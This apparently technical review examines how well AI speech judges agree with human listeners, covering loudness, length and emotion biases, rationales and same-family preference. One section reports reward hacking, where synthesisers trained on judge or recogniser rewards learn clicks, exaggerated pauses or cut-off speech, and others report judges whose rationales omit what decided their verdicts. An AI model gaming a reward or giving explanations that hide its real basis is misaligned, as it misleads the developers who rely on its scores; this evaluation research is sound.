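Developers do not always revalidate a judge when they switch to a newer model. *TontaubeV1* (2026), a report on a speech synthesiser, used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare prosody but cited a system-level correlation of 0.905 from an earlier benchmark, whose main judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro. The report states that nobody had independently validated the exact method with the newer model. In one comparison, listeners preferred the new synthesiser 70% of the time, while the judge preferred it 82% of the time. The two tests used different recordings and treated ties differently, so it is unclear how much of the gap was the judge's error.

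### The newest judges compared with listeners

Gemini 3.8 Flash, which Google released in September 2026, appears to be the newest speech judge whose ratings have been checked against human listeners in published work. *DRAMA-Eval* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used it to compare synthetic versions of dramatic scenes and conversations with the original recordings. For each quality, the judge chose the better version or a tie. It received every pair in both orders, and a version won only if the judge chose it both times.

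Gemini's agreement with single human raters on the expressiveness of individual lines was 66.0%. Its agreement with the most common human verdict was 71.9%, on 69 cases where at least two people gave the same answer. Agreement on whole scenes was higher, reaching 81.6% with the most common verdict on how natural the interaction sounded.

These percentages include half a point whenever the judge calls a tie and people pick a winner, or the reverse. A judge that always answered "tie" would therefore score 50% plus half the share of human ties. If people called ties a third of the time, it would score 66.7%, slightly more than Gemini scored against individual raters on expressiveness. Hu and colleagues don't report how often people called ties or how well they agreed with each other, so the result could come from a fairly good judge or from one that adds little information.

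The judge preferred some synthetic speech to the original recordings. On expressiveness, it gave ByteDance's SeedAudio 64.2 in Chinese and 57.0 in English, where 50 means the synthetic speech matched the real recording. The paper doesn't report listeners' scores for this comparison, so we can't tell whether people also find SeedAudio more expressive than the original speakers.

No published study seems to have compared a Gemini 4 or GPT-6 model's judgments of speech with those of human listeners. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, 2026, and *DecisionTraceBench* (2026) tested it on full audio recordings, but the task was to follow the information in a conversation, not to rate how the speakers sounded. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026) tested GPT-6 Luna as a judge and scored it against verdicts from other language models.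 GPT-6 Astra cannot judge speech because it accepts only text and images, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page.

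## Loudness, length and cheerful delivery: the SpeechJudgeAudit experiments

In the Salesforce study, clipping seemed to lower Gemini's prosody scores even though the speaker's manner was unchanged, but eight clips were too few to be sure. In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues looked for such errors on a larger scale. They changed one property of a recording at a time and checked whether judges then preferred it. They call an easily heard property an acoustic shortcut if it changes a quality score despite being irrelevant, or if it changes the score much more than it changes listeners' judgments. They found that volume, richer wording and happy delivery were all shortcuts by this definition.

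### Six judges and fifteen listeners

The audit covers two general-purpose judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and four trained to rate speech: UniSRM, SQ-LLM and two versions of SpeechJudge. One SpeechJudge version, BTRM, scores only single clips, so the pairwise results come from the other five judges. All six rate naturalness or overall quality, not empathy.

Huo and colleagues prepared three sets of recordings, which they released with their tests as SpeechJudgeAudit:

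- For volume, they took 80 synthesised sentences and shifted each one up and down by 3 and 6 decibels. A rise of 6 decibels roughly doubles the height of the sound wave.
- For wording, they synthesised 149 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, one concise and one richer. "Perth is used for other settlements worldwide" has a richer partner more than twice as long.
- For emotion, they used 800 human recordings, in which ten speakers each read 20 sentences in a neutral, happy, sad and angry voice.

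Fifteen native or near-native English speakers also compared 60 of the pairs. They chose the clip with better "overall naturalness and speech quality" or called a tie.

The table shows how often the changed recording won, with a tie counted as half a win, so 0.5 means no preference. The judges received every pair in both orders to offset position bias. The judges' figures cover all the pairs, while the listeners' cover only 12 to 18 per column.

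| Judge | 6 dB louder | Richer wording | Happy, against neutral | Sad, against neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpeechJudge-GRM | 0.541 | 0.570 | 0.478 | 0.392 |
| UniSRM | 0.575 | 0.846 | 0.598 | 0.555 |
| SQ-LLM | 0.591 | 0.755 | 0.551 | 0.328 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.566 | 0.664 | 0.470 | 0.366 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.616 | 0.701 | 0.558 | 0.372 |
| Average of the judges | 0.578 | 0.707 | 0.531 | 0.403 |
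| Listeners | 0.612 | 0.547 | 0.407 | 0.217 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newer model, favoured loud, richly worded and happy clips more than Gemini 2.5 Pro did. The judges showed no consistent preference for a speaker's gender, or between North American and British accents.

### A louder copy of the same recording

All five judges slightly preferred the louder copy at 6 decibels. The average was 0.578, which means the louder copy won about 16 percentage points more often than it lost. At 3 decibels the average was only 0.513.

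Listeners preferred the louder copy at least as strongly (0.612, with a 95% interval from 0.548 to 0.671). The judges were therefore right if the score is meant to predict which clip people will pick in a listening test. But if it is meant to show which synthesiser speaks better, both the judges and the listeners were wrong, because the two clips contain the same performance and any user can turn up the volume. Huo and colleagues consider the preference an error for this reason, and I think most developers would too. A listening test with unmatched volumes would have the same flaw.

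The reference copies were quiet, 7 decibels below the level the researchers used for the emotion recordings. Raising them by 6 decibels brought them close to that level, so judges may have preferred the louder clips partly because they were easier to hear. The experiment does not show that judges would favor a louder version of a recording that already had a normal volume.

A hushed condolence is usually quieter than a brisk one, so the preference for louder clips works against it. Huo and colleagues advise adjusting all clips to the same loudness before judging. They did not test this, but in their volume experiment it would make the two clips in each pair identical again. With real replies, it would also remove some of the softness, because speaking softly is partly a matter of volume. The pace, pauses and breathiness would remain.

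### Longer replies and richer wording

Earlier experiments had suggested that speech judges prefer longer replies. Manakul and colleagues took pairs of chatbot answers that people had rated as ties, where one transcript was at least five tokens (words or pieces of words) longer. Every judge chose the longer answer more often than the shorter one. This bias had little effect on the ranking of the chatbots, because ties made up only about 20% of the data and the bias did not favour any particular chatbot.

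*MTalk-Bench* measured the same preference in ordinary comparisons between spoken replies. Qwen-Omni-Turbo preferred the longer reply by 17.3 percentage points (58.6% against 41.4%), GPT-4o Realtime by 14.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 4.1, compared with 12.9 for people. The paper concludes that model judges overvalue length, but its figures support this only weakly. The 95% intervals for Qwen-Omni-Turbo and GPT-4o Realtime overlap with the interval for people, and Gemini favoured length less than people did. Some of the longer replies may also have been better, since the comparisons did not hold content fixed.

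To separate duration from wording, Huo and colleagues lengthened the concise clips by either adding silence or repeating the sentence. Added silence affected UniSRM so strongly that the table shows that model separately. The last column is calculated from the published figures.

| Comparison (preference for the first clip) | All five judges | UniSRM | Other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise with added silence, against concise | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.49 |
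| Concise said twice, against concise | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| Richer, against concise | 0.71 | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| Richer, against concise with silence to match | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.63 |

The judges mostly rewarded the additional wording. Neither extra duration alone nor repetition made them prefer a clip. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a partial exception, since its preference for the richer clip fell from 0.664 to 0.544 once the durations matched.

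A longer sentence might give a synthesiser more room for natural rhythm, so the richer clips might really sound better. But the listeners' preference for them was 0.547, with an interval from 0.464 to 0.627, so the judges' average of 0.707 is probably too high. SpeechJudge-GRM's 0.570, however, is well within that interval and may not be a bias.

Text judges differ at least as much. In *Judging the Judges*, Soumik (2026) paired 50 answers with versions about 2.8 times as long that added elaboration but no new facts. Llama 3.3 preferred the longer version by 44 percentage points, Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40 and Gemini 2.5 Flash by 24. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards the shorter version by 4 and 12 points, but with only 50 pairs, differences that small could easily be chance.

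Gemini 2.5 Pro appears in three of these experiments. On the same scale, it favoured the longer item by 40 points in Soumik's text pairs, 33 in the audit and 4 in *MTalk-Bench*. The tasks differ, but one plausible reason for the variation is that length matters most when two replies are otherwise similar. If so, length bias would do the most harm in comparisons between closely matched systems.

### Remedies for length bias

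The simplest remedy is to tell the judge to ignore length. When Huo and colleagues did this with Gemini 3.1 Pro, its preference for richer wording fell from 0.701 to 0.695. The prompt that Manakul and colleagues list for their chatbot comparisons included such an instruction, but the judges still favoured longer answers.

De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues (2025), in *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews*, are more optimistic, concluding that telling judges to disregard length works. They gave two text judges this instruction when comparing computer-written interviews, then used a regression to look for any remaining effect. Total length had a minimal effect, slightly favouring shorter interviews, but interviews with longer individual turns still did better. They didn't test the judges without the instruction, so they can't show that it made a difference.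 Soumik tried several other strategies, including detailed rubrics and step-by-step reasoning, and found none that reduced the preference for length in every model.

Adding silence to match the durations doesn't help either (0.70 in the table), but matching the words does. A developer comparing speech synthesisers can remove the problem by having them all read the same text. Voice assistants write their own replies, so their developers would have to compare only replies of similar length and discard the rest.

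A statistical correction keeps all the data. Soumik mentions length-controlled win rates, which estimate how a system would do if its replies were as long as its rival's. A simple version fits the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × d

where p is the probability that the judge picks system A, d is how much longer A's reply is, and b is the effect of length. The developer then reports the win rate implied by a alone. This removes the whole effect of length, including any part that listeners share. To remove only the bias, the developer would subtract the difference between the judge's b and the listeners' b.

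For example, suppose A's replies always have the richer wording and A wins 65% of the judge's comparisons, which is 0.62 on the equation's scale. In the audit, the preference for richer wording is 0.88 on that scale for the judges and 0.19 for the listeners. Subtracting the difference of 0.69 from A's 0.62 leaves −0.07, or a win rate of 48%. But the listeners' interval is wide, so the corrected win rate could be anywhere from about 40% to 56%. The correction needs far more human comparisons than the audit collected, and no published study seems to have tested it on speech judges.

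### Happy and sad delivery

Three of the five judges clearly preferred happy to neutral delivery, while listeners leaned towards neutral. Both groups marked down sad delivery, but listeners did so more heavily (0.217, against 0.403 for the judges). Position bias may explain part of that gap, because when a judge's verdict follows the order of the clips, averaging over both orders pulls the result towards 0.5, which means no preference. SQ-LLM, whose verdicts on emotion depended least on order, also had the strongest preference against sad clips.

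The judges and listeners were not asked whether the emotion suited the words. A listener could reasonably find a sorrowful reading of "One two three, where is your breakfast", one of the test sentences, unnatural, but might prefer a subdued reading of "I'm so sorry". Marking down sad speech was therefore defensible given the question in the audit, but it becomes a mistake if a developer treats the quality score as a measure of empathy.

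SpeechJudge-GRM gave one speaker's neutral reading of the breakfast sentence 9 out of 10 and the sad reading 2. Sad speech tends to be slow, with more pauses, and the AEQ-Bench rubric counts patient pacing and natural pauses as signs of good delivery. So a quality judge could penalise the slow reading of the condolence for the pace and pauses that make it comforting.

Suppose two voices are equally good, except that one adapts when a prompt calls for a subdued reply and the other always sounds neutral. If 30 of 100 test prompts call for a subdued reply, and those replies do as well as the sad clips did, the adaptive voice would win about 47% of the model judges' comparisons and 42% of the listeners'. It would lose with both, so replacing the model judge with people would not help unless the developer also changed the question.

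A better test would compare clips with the same intended emotion, or have the judge assess how well each clip suits the situation. The second option requires a judge that can recognize the emotion. Park and colleagues asked six judges to identify which of eight emotions was expressed in acted recordings, and their accuracy ranged from 13% (about chance) to 68%. Telling the judge which emotion to expect is a risky substitute, because a wrong label can override the audio.

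### Why comparisons reveal more than scores

Most of these preferences were weak or absent when the judges scored one clip at a time. SQ-LLM always gave the louder copy the same score as the original, yet preferred it in direct comparisons. Adding a second of silence at each end left UniSRM's score unchanged for 86% of clips, but the padded clip won only 7% of direct comparisons.

One reason is that the scales are coarse. If extra volume raises a judge's assessment by a tenth of a point, a clip that scored 4 will usually still score 4. When the judge compares two otherwise identical clips, that tenth of a point can decide the result because it is the only difference. Scores given separately also vary at random, which can hide a small shift.

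Pointwise scoring does not solve the problem. Emotion significantly affected the scores of four of the five judges that could score single clips, and the coarse scale hides real differences in quality along with irrelevant ones. In AudioJudge, GPT-4o-audio was much less accurate when it scored clips separately. Huo and colleagues recommend reporting both pointwise and pairwise results. The judges' written explanations rarely named the property that had changed, so they are little help in finding a shortcut.

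### Training a voice on a flawed score

When a developer uses a judge only to compare systems, a preference for louder speech does harm only if one system is louder than another. Training a synthesiser with the judge's scores as its reward can create that difference, because the synthesiser learns whatever raises the reward, and speaking louder is probably easier to learn than sounding sympathetic. Researchers call it reward hacking when the reward rises but the quality it is supposed to measure does not.

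The clearest examples in speech come from reward models simpler than the judges in the audit. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *RRPO*, studied a speech synthesiser whose reward came from an emotion recogniser. The synthesiser learned to produce mouth clicks and harsh consonants that the recogniser misclassified as emotion. The researchers then made the recogniser harder to exploit, partly by training it on blended recordings and slightly distorted inputs. Twenty listeners rated the results from 1 to 5.

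| Training method | Emotional expressiveness | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Original synthesiser | 3.27 | 3.65 |
| Example recordings | 3.52 | 3.72 |
| Reward from the ordinary recogniser | 3.65 | 3.61 |
| Reward from the hardened recogniser | 3.78 | 3.81 |

Training with the ordinary recogniser made the voice more expressive than training on examples did. The voice also seemed less natural, although the confidence intervals for naturalness overlap. The hardened recogniser did better on both measures. A developer who checked only expressiveness would have missed the clicks.

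The same problem can occur with pace and pauses. In *Imitation Learning for Elder-Facing Speech Synthesis* (2026), a reward model learned from expert recordings for older listeners. The synthesiser exaggerated the experts' slow pace, with too many pauses and drawn-out speech, and older adults gave it some of the lowest ratings in the experiment. A judge that rewards patient pacing could lead a synthesiser to exaggerate it in the same way when delivering a condolence.

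Generated speech can be too short or too long. The synthesiser in *Mitigating Hallucinations in LM-Based TTS Models via Distribution Alignment Using GFlowNets* (2025) learned to cut its speech off early. In *No Verifiable Reward for Prosody* (2025), rewarding accurate transcription flattened the voice's pitch, and adding a reward for resembling the target speaker produced recordings that often failed to stop.

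Some of these incentives are easy to remove. Matching the loudness of clips before judging removes the reward for volume, and trimming silence from the ends removes the reward for padding. A penalty can discourage excess length, as in *AffectGPT-RL* (2026), where an emotion-recognition model had learned to list as many emotion words as possible. Richer wording and cheerfulness are harder to handle because users sometimes need them. For those, a developer would have to ask listeners whose ratings weren't used in training whether each of the trained voice's replies suited the person it was meant for.

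## Explanations that come with the score: SpeechJudge, SpeechCritic and REAL-Judge

If the judge explained what it had heard, a developer could notice early that it was rewarding volume or cheerfulness. Many newer speech judges write an explanation, or rationale, before giving a verdict. Wang, Zhao and colleagues call this "explanation-based speech quality evaluation" in *SpeechLLM-as-Judges*. The judge describes the audio, applies the rubric to that description, and gives a score or picks a winner. For the two readings of the condolence, it might write that clip A is slow and quiet with a pause after "sorry", clip B is brisk and even, and A is better because the rubric asks for patient pacing.

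A rationale can fail in two ways. The verdict may not follow from it, for example if the judge praises clip A's pacing and then picks clip B. The rationale may also describe the audio incorrectly or omit the feature that decided the verdict. If clip A is identical to clip B but louder, and the judge picks A for its "more natural prosody", the verdict follows from the rationale, but a developer reading it would not learn that volume decided the result. Readers can detect the first kind of failure from the text alone, but they have to listen to the clips to detect the second.

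### How the three judges learned to explain

SpeechJudge learned to judge naturalness, REAL-Judge learned to judge lifelikeness, and SpeechCritic learned to judge how well a translated line matches the original recording, but none of the three learned to rate empathy.

SpeechJudge, which recognised almost no ties on ParaPairAudioBench, has by far the most human data. In *SpeechJudge*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 69 annotators compare 99,000 pairs of synthetic clips and choose the more natural clip in each. The researchers discarded ties and pairs in which one clip was much less intelligible, which left 42,000 pairs for training.

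Gemini 2.5 Flash, not the annotators, wrote the rationales. It analysed the intonation, pacing and articulation of both clips and scored each from 1 to 10. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, to reproduce Gemini's full answers on the 25,000 pairs where Gemini's preference matched the human one. They used the other 17,000 pairs for reinforcement learning, in which Qwen wrote its own rationale and verdict and received a reward of 1 if the verdict matched the human choice and −1 if it did not. The finished judge agreed with people on 77.2% of 1,000 test pairs, all of which the annotators had judged unanimously.

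This procedure checks Gemini's verdicts but not its descriptions. With only two options, a judge that detects no difference and invents one will still be right half the time. Gemini agreed with people on about 60% of the training pairs. If it had either detected the difference or guessed at random, about two-thirds of the rationales that passed the check would have come with lucky guesses. The true share is probably lower, because Gemini may often have had partial evidence and the human labels contain errors. Still, SpeechJudge probably learned from many descriptions of differences that nobody could hear.

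*REAL* raises the same objection and tries to address it by cross-checking the analyses of several models. Two audio models independently analyse a pair of Chinese speech clips, while a third model records when each character is spoken. A text model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then compares the analyses. If they disagree about a pause or an emotion, it sends the audio models back to that part of the recording. The final report links each time interval to what happens there, the quality it affects and the overall preference.

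The developers kept 11,947 reports whose verdicts matched SpeechJudge's human labels and trained MiMo-Audio to write similar ones. They inserted a time marker every two seconds in the audio input. Cross-examination probably removes some invented details, but two models can both describe a pause that isn't there, and the developers report no human check of the explanations.

On 400 Chinese pairs from SpeechJudge's test set, REAL-Judge agreed with people 84.4% of the time, compared with 83.0% for SpeechJudge and 68.4% for MiMo-Audio before training. A second test used 207 pairs from newer synthesisers, and its annotators considered expressiveness along with naturalness and pronunciation. On this test, REAL-Judge scored 65.4%, slightly less than Gemini 3.1 Pro (67.3%), which had no special training for the task.

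SpeechCritic needs much less human data. In *SpeechCritic*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), who also ran the audit of volume, wording and emotion, gave listeners an English recording and two Japanese versions of it. Listeners chose the better version overall, then compared the two on speaker, emotion, timing, pronunciation and audio faults, with ties allowed. For emotion, they were told to choose the version that better matched the type and intensity of emotion in the original, not the more emotional one. Of the qualities the three judges learned to rate, this match is the closest to suitable expressiveness.

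The researchers used 315 of these comparisons to improve Gemini 3.1 Pro's labels. Without this help, Gemini labeled 20% of the individual qualities as ties, while people labeled 55% as ties. The researchers therefore looked for acoustic measurements that predicted the listeners' answers. The best predictor for emotion was the difference in arousal between each version and the original. They converted the measurements into probabilities for "A", "tie" and "B" and gave them to Gemini as hints that it could override.

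The hints raised Gemini's average F1 score on the individual qualities from 42.3 to 48.5 out of 100, but did not detectably change its accuracy on the overall choice. Gemini then wrote verdicts and rationales for more than 10,000 new comparisons, and the researchers trained Qwen2.5-Omni-7B on about 8,000 of them. After further training, the best version matched the listeners' overall choice 73.9% of the time. A single listener matches the majority 85.8% of the time, which is slightly inflated because that listener's own vote counts towards the majority.

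### Agreement with and without a rationale

The idea that a judge rates better when it explains its ratings comes from research on written text. In 2023, Chiang and Lee found that ChatGPT's ratings came closer to human ratings when it also had to explain them. The table compares speech judges with and without rationales. Each figure is the share of human choices that the judge matched, except in the last row, which gives Pearson correlations.

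| Judge | Quality | Without rationale | With rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, prompted | Naturalness | 60.6% | 52.9% |
| Kimi-Audio-7B, prompted | Naturalness | 67.0% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | Naturalness | 69.1% | 70.5% |
| SpeechJudge, trained | Naturalness | 72.7% | 77.2% |
| SpeechCritic, trained | Match with the original | 70.7% | 70.7% |
| GSRM, trained | Human-likeness | 0.25 | 0.47 |

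In the first three rows, only the prompt changed. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B dropped close to the level of random guessing when asked for an analysis first, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its weakness at following instructions and reasoning about several clips. Gemini's gain of 1.4 points on 1,000 pairs could be due to chance.

SpeechJudge's gain of 4.5 points is probably real, but the rationales may not account for all of it. Both versions were trained on the same pairs, but the one without rationales scores each clip separately, while the one with rationales compares the two clips. In AudioJudge, that difference alone had a large effect on GPT-4o-audio's accuracy. SpeechJudge's gain was larger on expressive speech (69.5% to 76.0%) than on ordinary speech (77.5% to 79.0%), which is encouraging, though the task was still to pick the clip that sounded more natural.

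The SpeechCritic row is the best-controlled comparison of trained judges, because the two versions differed only in whether the training answers included rationales. Each version was right on 205 of 290 comparisons. The version without rationales did slightly better on the individual qualities, with an average F1 of 53.0 against 51.5. With one training run each and so few comparisons, the experiment could have missed a difference of several points in either direction. There are no separate results for emotion.

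GSRM, a judge from Meta, had the largest gain. Shen, Jayashankar and colleagues (*GSRM*, 2026) built its training rationales by measuring the pitch, loudness and duration of every vowel and having GPT-4o interpret the measurements. The judge learned to write these analyses from the audio before giving its ratings. The figures in the table are for conversations from a voice system not in the training data. On these, the average ratings of two halves of the human panel correlated at 0.53, so GSRM's 0.47 is close to human consistency.

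Part of GSRM's advantage comes from the measurements in its rationales. When the researchers removed the detailed evidence and kept only the overall assessment, the correlation fell by about 0.08. Averaging 16 answers for each score also helped. Another predictor trained on the same ratings, but without rationales, nearly equalled GSRM on the familiar voice system (0.38 against 0.40) but did much worse on the new one (0.24 against 0.47). Rationales tied to measurements may therefore help a judge score unfamiliar voices.

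SpeechJudge's results suggest that rationales can also make a judge less accurate. Zhang and colleagues paired 500 recordings of two voice actors with commercial voice clones and counted the human recording as more natural. The version without rationales chose the human recording 50.4% of the time. The version trained only to imitate Gemini's rationales did so 40.8% of the time, worse than guessing, and reinforcement learning raised this to 62.4%. The researchers suspect that imitation made the model memorise Gemini's patterns of reasoning. They did not ask listeners whether the human recordings sounded more natural, so some of the choices counted as errors may be reasonable preferences for a good clone.

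No published experiment seems to compare the same speech judge with and without a rationale on empathy or expressiveness. *Reflecting Twice before Speaking with Empathy* (2026) comes closest. It describes EmpathyEval, a judge that writes descriptive assessments of empathy in Chinese spoken dialogue and whose scores had an average correlation of 0.71 with human ratings. The paper compares EmpathyEval with the untrained model it was built from, which shows that training helped but not whether the descriptions did. It evaluates the descriptions by how much their wording overlaps with reference texts, which does not establish that they describe the audio accurately.

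### Whether rationales mention what changed the verdict

In the *Louder, Longer, Livelier* audit, the researchers knew what they had changed in each clip, so they could check the rationales against the audio. They did this by searching for words that named the change, such as "loud", "quiet" or "volume".

| Change to the clip | Judges checked | Rationales that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | UniSRM | under 1% |
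| Silence added at both ends | UniSRM | about 1% |
| Richer wording | Gemini 3.1 Pro, SpeechJudge-GRM, UniSRM | 0% to 3% |
| Sentence said twice | Four judges | 6% to 28% |

In the volume and silence tests, every UniSRM rationale used broad terms such as "prosody", "naturalness" or "quality". When judges scored the emotional recordings one at a time, their rationales tended to identify the right emotion for only 3 of the 16 combinations of judge and emotion.

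Added silence is the most convincing case. UniSRM almost always rejected the clip with a second of silence at each end, so the silence must have caused most of those verdicts, yet its rationales hardly ever mentioned it. The evidence on volume is weaker because UniSRM only slightly preferred louder clips. Volume therefore probably decided a minority of its verdicts, and there is no reason for a rationale to mention volume when it didn't affect the verdict.

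Counting words also misses indirect descriptions of emotion. The researchers deliberately excluded "tone", "intonation" and "expressive" from the emotion list, so a rationale that praised a happy clip's "lively intonation" would not count as mentioning emotion. The phrase seems a fair description of happy speech, but a developer reading it would not learn that the judge was rewarding cheerfulness.

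A model can describe speech accurately and still misjudge it. When SpeechJudge-GRM gave the sad reading of the breakfast sentence 2 out of 10, its rationale correctly noted slow pacing and noticeable pauses, but called them unnatural and robotic and did not mention that the speaker might be sad. In their own error analysis, Zhang and colleagues found that SpeechJudge sometimes made similar mistakes, penalising high-pitched emotional speech as unnatural or preferring a clean but robotic clip to a livelier one with slight background noise.

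### Why SpeechJudge's reasons usually match its verdicts

Zhang and colleagues report that SpeechJudge's verdict is consistent with its stated reasons 98.2% of the time. They used a text model, DeepSeek-V3, to read each rationale without the audio and check that the clip described as worse also received the lower score. This result does not contradict the audit. If SpeechJudge scored a louder copy higher and gave "natural prosody" as the reason, the answer would pass this check but fail the audit's.

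A consistent answer also doesn't prove that the reasons produced the verdict, since a model could pick a winner first and then write reasons to fit. A better test is to alter the rationale and see whether the answer changes. Mousavi and colleagues did this in 2025 with audio models answering general questions, and *Louder, Longer, Livelier* reports that the final answers often depended on the rationales. But a verdict can depend on a rationale that misdescribes the sound.

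Zhang and colleagues asked speech researchers to rate how well some rationales matched the audio, from 1 (mostly invented) to 3 (correct, with concrete details). SpeechJudge averaged 2.17 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 2.00, where a 2 means that the general assessment was right but the details were coarse or partly wrong. The published averages are consistent with a sample of only about 20 ratings per model, so they are a rough guide. They suggest that a developer can often trust SpeechJudge's general impression of a clip but should check any specific claim about a pause or a rise in pitch.

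### Convincing rationales for wrong verdicts

Huo and colleagues tested SpeechCritic's rationales on more listeners. Ten Japanese speakers heard the clips, then compared two anonymous rationales from different versions of the judge. Both rationales always supported the same overall winner, so raters could not favour one just because they agreed with its choice.

Reinforcement learning seemed to improve the rationales, although it rewarded only correct verdicts. In 28 comparisons of rationales from before and after training, listeners found the evidence more accurate and specific after training in 11 and before training in one. They saw no meaningful difference in the other 16.

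One version of SpeechCritic learned from a larger model that wrote long, detailed explanations. Listeners preferred its evidence to that of a more concise version in 13 comparisons, and preferred the concise version's evidence in 2. But this advantage appeared mainly when at least one verdict on an individual quality was wrong, or when both versions had picked the wrong overall winner. The extra detail may have made mistakes more believable. It could also mislead a team that reviews a judge by reading its explanations, especially if the reviewers don't listen to the clips.

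The listeners' ratings were unstable. When the researchers repeated a comparison, the overall preference was the same only 27% of the time, less than the 33% expected from random choices among the three options. Agreement on the more specific questions ranged from 41% to 64%. The text model GPT-5.4 was a poor substitute for the listeners, as its scores for how precisely a rationale located its evidence barely predicted which rationale they considered better supported.

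Repeating the judgement may be a better guide to whether a verdict is right. Huo and colleagues sampled 20 answers to each comparison from five judges and measured how often the answers agreed. A correct verdict had higher agreement than an incorrect one 58% to 68% of the time, where chance would give 50%. The signal is modest, but a developer could use it to decide which clips to send to human listeners.

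## When the judge and the judged model share a family

SpeechJudge and SpeechCritic were both trained from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, using explanations written by Google's Gemini models. A developer who used SpeechJudge to compare a Google voice with an Alibaba voice would therefore have a judge related to both.

A judge may show same-family preference, which means scoring its own output, or a related model's, higher than listeners and unrelated judges do. In StyleSet, GPT-4o-audio scored both its own clips and those of a related model, GPT-4o-mini-audio. Judges trained from the same base model may also make the same mistakes, even if they favour no system, in which case their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

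### Why a high score proves nothing

A judge that ranks its own family first may be right. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) show how misleading a judge's raw preference for its own family can be. They had models from four open families compare replies to 194 written prompts. No model judged its own replies, so the experiment measures only preference for other models in the same family. In the table, a tie counts as half a win, and the last column naively compares a judge's support for its own family with its support for the other three.

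| Family that replied | Wins with its own family's judge | Wins with the other three judges | Difference (points) | Naive measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 62.0% | 54.4% | +7.6 | +16 |
| Llama | 54.2% | 50.9% | +3.4 | +6 |
| Gemma | 54.3% | 45.9% | +8.4 | +6 |
| Yi | 49.7% | 42.1% | +7.6 | 0 |

The Qwen and Yi judges favored replies from their own families by the same amount when different judges are compared on the same family's replies, which removes the effect of quality. The naive measure makes the Qwen judge look heavily biased and the Yi judge look fair, mostly because Qwen produced the strongest replies and Yi the weakest. That measure's correlation with reply quality was 0.95.

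Speech experiments often have listeners' scores too, which allow a second correction:

preference = (judge − listeners, for relatives) − (judge − listeners, for other models)

The subtraction removes general leniency. A judge might still overrate its relatives for a reason unrelated to family, such as a tendency to score polished voices highly that many model judges share. Repeating the calculation for an unrelated judge and subtracting the result removes that as well. The listeners' scores cancel out in this last step, so the final figure measures only how the two judges differ. The listeners' scores are still needed to determine which judge is closer to human opinion.

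### GPT-4o-audio's scores for its own family

In the StyleSet role-plays, GPT-4o-audio showed no overall sign of favouring its own family as a judge. It judged dialogues from all four models realistic more often than listeners did. On a scale from 0 to 1, the excess was 0.29 for its own dialogues and 0.53 for GPT-4o-mini-audio's, an average of 0.41. The average was also 0.41 for the competitors, with 0.48 for Step-Audio and 0.34 for Qwen-2.5-Omni.

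The table gives the same calculation for all three StyleSet measures, using the averages that Chiang and colleagues published. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is unrelated to any of the four models, is the control judge.

| Measure | GPT-4o-audio's excess for OpenAI models | Its excess for the other two | Difference | Gemini's difference | GPT-4o-audio's minus Gemini's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style instructions (1 to 5) | +0.01 | +0.57 | −0.56 | −0.45 | −0.11 |
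| Role-play style (1 to 5) | +0.77 | +1.41 | −0.64 | +0.06 | −0.70 |
| Role-play realism (0 to 1) | +0.41 | +0.41 | 0.00 | +0.39 | −0.39 |

The last column is negative on every measure, whereas it would be positive if GPT-4o-audio favoured OpenAI's models. GPT-4o-audio judged role-plays leniently, but it was at least as lenient towards competitors' models as towards OpenAI's. The figure for realism probably has more to do with Gemini, which exaggerated the gap between the OpenAI models and the other two.

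However, a compressed scale could hide a preference for the judge's own family. GPT-4o-audio's average role-play scores for the four models ranged only from 3.62 to 4.18, while listeners' ranged from 2.28 to 3.39. A judge that bunches its scores near the top will exceed listeners' scores most for the weakest systems, which here were the competitors.

The recordings of real people allow a rough check because they are unrelated to either judge. A straight line through a judge's score for those recordings and its average for the two unrelated models predicts what the judge should give the OpenAI models at the quality listeners heard. For role-play style, the line predicts an average of 4.09 from GPT-4o-audio, and the actual average was 4.11. For realism, it predicts 0.77, and the actual average was 0.88. The realism gap could be a slight preference, but Gemini's average for the same models was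 further above its own line (0.31), so family is a poor explanation.

This is still a small test of one judge and two related models, with 20 clips per model on each task. If we treat the two judges' scores as independent, the −0.11 for style instructions has a standard error of about 0.45, so the test could easily have missed a real preference of half a point.

Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4o-audio might favour its own speech, but noted that listeners and Gemini also ranked it first on the style instructions. This agreement supports the ranking, but GPT-4o-audio could still have inflated its own margin, which would matter when two systems are close.

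### Qwen judges that preferred GPT's delivery

AEQ-Bench has judges from both families, so it allows the comparison in both directions. Both Qwen-Omni judges rated GPT-4o-audio's delivery higher than their own family's, although listeners did not. The margins were small, between 0.05 and 0.14 on the three-point scale, but a strong preference for their own family should have pushed the scores the other way.

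As a judge, GPT-4o-audio scored most systems lower than listeners did. Relative to listeners' scores, it rated itself 0.11 points higher than the other four systems. This difference is not evidence of self-preference, because the two unrelated Qwen-Omni judges gave GPT-4o-audio a larger advantage, about 0.24 points, on the same calculation.

A ceiling effect also limits this comparison. Listeners gave Qwen3-Omni's delivery an average of 1.24, where 1 is the best possible rating, so no judge could rate it more than 0.24 points better than they did. LLaMA-Omni2, at 1.99, had four times as much room for a better rating. The ceiling would hide some of any extra credit the Qwen judges gave models from their own family, but it can't explain why they ranked GPT-4o-audio first.

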